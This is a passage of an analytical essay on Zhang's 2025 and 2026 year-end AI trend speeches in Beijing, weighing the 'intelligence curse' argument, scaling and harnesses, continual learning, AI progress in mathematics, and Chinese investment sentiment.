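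One doubt about the argument is whether AI can climb the whole pyramid, because much of what experienced people know is tacit, learned by practice and never written down. Drago discusses this barrier in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), and the American payroll data give it some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on formal, written knowledge, but had risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This fits the first step of the pyramid and suggests that the later steps could be slow. The finding is less reassuring in the long run, because people acquire tacit knowledge by starting as juniors.

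Critics can also point out that governments already support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Voters and families care about them, so economic return is not the only motive. If AGI made most goods very cheap, supporting everyone might also cost its owners only a small part of their wealth. But today's pensioners are supported by a working majority with votes and bargaining power, and there is no modern example of a state where the majority has lost its economic value. People who depended on the generosity of a few owners would lose that support if the owners changed their minds.

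The remedies also conflict with some proposals for AI safety. Spreading powerful AI widely reduces the power of a few owners, but it also gives the technology to people who would misuse it. Someone who fears misuse or loss of control may prefer a few closely supervised laboratories, which is the concentration of power that worries Drago and Laine. The curse also assumes that somebody controls AGI, and ownership matters much less if nobody does.

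Zhang's answer is "human-centred AI" (以人为本的AI), and she writes that the key is to rewrite incentives, not to stop the technology. This agrees with Drago and Laine's diagnosis. But she does not say on her slides whose incentives should change or who would change them. She could have proposed taxes on automation, public ownership of some AI, or subsidies for companies that train beginners, each with different costs and opponents. She leaves out Drago and Laine's call for more democratic institutions, which might have been awkward to recommend at a Chinese industry event. Their hope that users will control their own AI is also hard to reconcile with default AI, which nobody chooses to switch on.

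Zhang ends by saying that the real test is how to make clever machines go on needing people, rather than how to make machines cleverer. Taken literally, the question is slightly misplaced, because in Drago and Laine's argument the owners of the machines stop needing people. Keeping people necessary to the owners is also a fragile goal, since it could require society to hold back useful automation or preserve jobs that machines do better. Citizens with votes and a share in the ownership of AI could insist on schools and hospitals whether or not anyone needed their labour, much as Norwegians benefit from oil that most of them have no part in producing.

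## The December 2026 speech: a "second prologue" for AI

Zhang opened the next year-end gala in Beijing on 1 December 2026 with a report called *AI第二序章：2026人工智能产业趋势判断* ("AI's Second Prologue: Judgments on AI Industry Trends in 2026"). Jazzyear summarized it two days later in an event recap, 网易's *2000余人次到场、120余位嘉宾共话AI“第二序章”* (2026). The full text was not available. Her judgments on intelligence and science are known in outline, but those on business and society are not, so it is unknown whether she dropped any of her 2025 claims about jobs or safety.

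The gala drew more than 2,000 attendances (one person may count more than once) and over 120 speakers, and more than 20,000 people watched online. Jazzyear also used it to announce two lists, one of Chinese technology companies and one of investors. A company that Zhang praised on stage might therefore have been a candidate for one of her company's lists, which is another reason for caution about her examples.

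Zhang presented twenty judgments, down from thirty, in four groups: the "infinity" (无限) of intelligence, science, business and society. Science did not have its own group in 2025, when the groups were technology, products, industry and society.

### A prologue instead of a second half

Zhang compares today's AI to a newborn baby. The first prologue was the emergence of intelligence, and the second is its growth. Jazzyear writes that AI may have only just finished the first prologue after 70 years, or since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field under its present name.

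She adds that AI is moving from a finite game, aimed at solving particular tasks, to an infinite one that includes science, engineering, business and society. The distinction comes from James Carse, an American scholar of religion, who wrote in 1986 that people play finite games to win and infinite games to keep playing. A benchmark is finite in this sense because the contest ends once a model gets every question right, while scientific research continues because each answer raises new questions.

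The theme contradicts what she told the audience in December 2025, that the "second half" of AI had begun. A year later she said that AI was nowhere near it. The new claim had appeared before the gala, in the headline of the October anniversary essay on 网易.

Part of the explanation may be that the phrase had changed meaning. Zhang had used it for a shift in research from training models better to choosing better problems, but by mid-2026 some of the Chinese trade press used it for a commercial shift. *AI进入下半场* ("AI Enters Its Second Half") (产业家, 2026), published on the technology site TMTPost, described a first half in which companies competed to train the strongest model and a second in which they compete to make models reliable, governable and profitable. In this view, models are no longer scarce, but computing power, practical settings and trust are.

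Someone who accepts that version could easily conclude that the research is mostly done. Zhang was right to resist that conclusion, because models kept gaining new abilities throughout 2026. Her own version of 2025 had also overstated the break.

The new theme is harder to prove wrong, however. The "second half" implied that better training would matter less, which a reader could check. Almost any future would fit "growth" in an "infinite game", including several years of slow progress. Jazzyear also has a commercial reason to like a story without an end, because it sells a conference every year about what comes next in AI.

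The comparison with a newborn suggests that most of AI's development lies ahead, but it doesn't indicate how long that will take. It is unknown whether Zhang gave a date for AGI. The comparison makes more sense as a claim about how much room for growth remains than as a description of what AI can already do, since she goes on to talk about research mathematics.

### Scaling, harnesses and learning on the job

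For years, scaling AI mostly meant improving it with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more data and more computation in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Zhang argues that scaling is still the main line of progress but now also includes post-training, in which developers refine the model with further tasks and feedback, and extra computation during use, which lets a model work on a question for longer before answering. It also includes improvements to the whole system around the model.

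This is a reasonable description of how laboratories work, but the wider definition makes the claim harder to disprove. If refinement, thinking time and better systems all count as scaling, it is hard to name an advance that doesn't. The kinds of scaling also differ in cost, since a developer pays for pre-training once per model but for longer thinking every time somebody asks a question. A judgment about which kind now contributes most would have been more useful to the audience.

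Zhang is more specific about the harness, the software that runs a model and organizes its tools. She expects the general part of harnesses to shrink and the specialist part to grow. She presumably has in mind that early coding harnesses had to lead a model through opening a file, changing it, running the tests and trying again, while a stronger model can manage these steps with less help. Somebody would still have to supply the stronger model with the details of a particular hospital's record system or a bank's approval rules.

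From this she concludes that a small model with the right knowledge and professional tools can be good value for some specialist tasks. This fits her 2025 arguments that companies were limited more by their data than by their choice of model, and that developers should measure success by cost. In *2026年人工智能趋势判断* (2026), a speech at Jazzyear's investment conference in August, Zhang put harnesses among the fields with high technical barriers and impatient investors. But if the general part is getting thinner, investors in a start-up that sells a general-purpose harness could see it lose its advantage when the next model comes out.

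Zhang also sees models moving towards continual learning, in which they learn from the tasks they carry out and the results they get. Today's models mostly learn first and work afterwards. The main obstacle she names is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores its skills in a shared set of parameters, so adjusting them for a new task can damage what it learned earlier.

Her metaphor depends most on this judgment. A child grows through experience, but a model that stays fixed after release grows only when its developer trains a replacement. In January, Tang Jie of Zhipu had said that models lack people's ability to learn continuously, and Zhang's account suggests that the problem was still unsolved in December.

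### Mathematics and the other sciences

Zhang's boldest claim in the speech is that AI may have advanced even faster in mathematics than in programming in 2026. Zhang cites the work of Peking University's AI4Math team on conjectures and formal proofs, and the recent progress and discussion around AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics until it was proved with AI in November 2026, weeks before the gala.

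The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level. The comparison with programming is harder to assess because there is no common scale for a single dramatic success, such as proving a famous theorem, and a higher success rate across many ordinary programming tasks. Still, it is revealing that she used programming as the standard for rapid progress, because a year earlier she had said that AI could write code but not build software.

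One likely reason for the speed is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass. Developers can similarly check code by running it and its tests, though passing tests doesn't guarantee that a program does what its users need.

Zhang also argues that mathematics benefits AI, and puts both claims into one headline: AI is conquering open mathematical problems, and mathematics is raising the upper limit of intelligence. The first claim is well supported. The second is more of a hope, and Jazzyear's own summary on 网易 says only that mathematics "may" become a basic tool for improving AI. Practice in mathematics could make a model better at long chains of reasoning in general, or mainly at mathematics.

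This matters for her expectation that the progress will spread to physics, chemistry and biology. A computer can check a proof on its own, but a chemist has to make the compound and a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. Lin Junyang had raised the same difficulty in January.

Zhang sees drug development, for example, moving from "molecule screening", in which AI searches known possibilities for promising candidates, to "native" drug design, in which AI presumably shapes the molecule from the start. (In 2025 she also used "native" to describe multimodal models and safety.) Better design could save years of laboratory work, but doctors would still have to test the drug on patients, which takes time however good the design is.

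She expects AI and quantum computing to help each other too, and describes a similar relation between AI and energy. Electricity now limits computing power, and computing power may in turn lead to breakthroughs in energy technology. The two effects have very different timescales. A data centre without a grid connection is a problem today, whereas in her August speech Zhang listed controlled nuclear fusion among the fields that need five to ten years of research and investors willing to wait a decade for a return.

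### Money, mood and China

Zhang's August speech is the better source on the mood of Chinese investors. She reported that in the first half of 2026, the number of private investment deals in China was 15.6 per cent higher than a year earlier and the amount invested was 91.6 per cent higher, which made the average deal about two thirds larger. Stock-market listings rose by 39.2 per cent. She interpreted this as money returning but going mainly to companies that looked safer.

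The figures cover private investment in general, not AI specifically, but she named general-purpose large models, Chinese-made GPUs and robots among the fields moving from "waiting for the future" to "looking for delivery". A first listing makes a distant payoff visible, and investors then want results sooner. She warned that the press or government policy can push expectations too high in such fields, and that a company's valuation may collapse if it stops reaching milestones.

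By the day of the gala, at least one commentator, 开森观察 (2026), had written in *AI产业进入2.0阶段，不要说泡沫更应该是调整* that anxiety was replacing the fear of missing out in the market. Nvidia's shares had fallen for six trading days in a row by 19 November, losing about 16 per cent, or $669 billion in market value. Investors were asking when the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on data centres would earn a return. The commentator called this an adjustment rather than a bursting bubble, because demand for computing was still huge.

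Both accounts can be right, because Zhang was describing Chinese private investment in the first half of the year, and 开森观察 was mostly describing American listed companies in November. AI can also keep improving while the people who paid for it lose money, if customers will not pay enough or rivals drive down prices. Zhang said in 2025 that 2024 had been the year of "commercial interrogation", but the label would also suit the end of 2026. Her idea of an infinite game is limited comfort to investors, because an investment fund normally has to return its money by a fixed date.

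In the known part of the December speech, Zhang conveyed little about China's technical position beyond choosing a Chinese university as her leading example in mathematics. She had also conveyed her view of China through examples in the 2025 speech. She was more direct in August. In her map of investment fields, lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, require the most patient capital, and she wrote that foreign "chokeholds" were forcing China to develop its own substitutes. She also listed international sanctions as a major risk.

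### Compared with 2025

| Subject | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of AI | The "second half" has begun | AI is far from a "second half" |
| Source of progress | A rising baseline of intelligence and a general training recipe | Scaling, in a much wider sense |
| Memory and learning | Memory as a trade-off between accuracy, speed and cost | Continual learning, with forgetting still a problem |
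| Programming | AI writes code but cannot build software | The standard against which to judge mathematics |
| Limits on computing | Waste and dependence on GPUs | Electricity |
| Necessary road to AGI | Native multimodality | Not known |
| Default AI | The central definition | Not known |
| Jobs, safety and the intelligence curse | Four judgments on society and the closing reflection | Not known |

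The claims that can be compared mostly became more ambitious. Zhang moved from what AI products could do for companies to what AI might discover, and the risks she is known to have named in December, forgetting and electricity, are obstacles to progress rather than dangers to people. But almost all the warnings in her 2025 slides came in the part on society, and the corresponding part of the 2026 speech is the one that is missing.

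It is therefore impossible to say whether her worry about people's economic role grew or faded. She touched on a related question in the section on mathematics, where she said that progress and discussion around the Riemann hypothesis had made mathematicians reconsider how machine reasoning relates to human understanding. Mathematicians who can verify a proof without understanding why it works may have lost part of their reason for doing mathematics, even though they have the result.

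The Riemann proof also complicates the drawing that accompanied the intelligence curse in 2025, in which AI replaces a company's staff layer by layer, starting with the most junior. Research mathematicians are far from entry-level, yet AI reached one of their hardest problems while many junior jobs still existed. The proof suggests that seniority is a poor guide to which tasks AI will take over first, and that how easily the results can be checked may be a better one. Still, the upper layers aren't necessarily about to disappear, since proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job.
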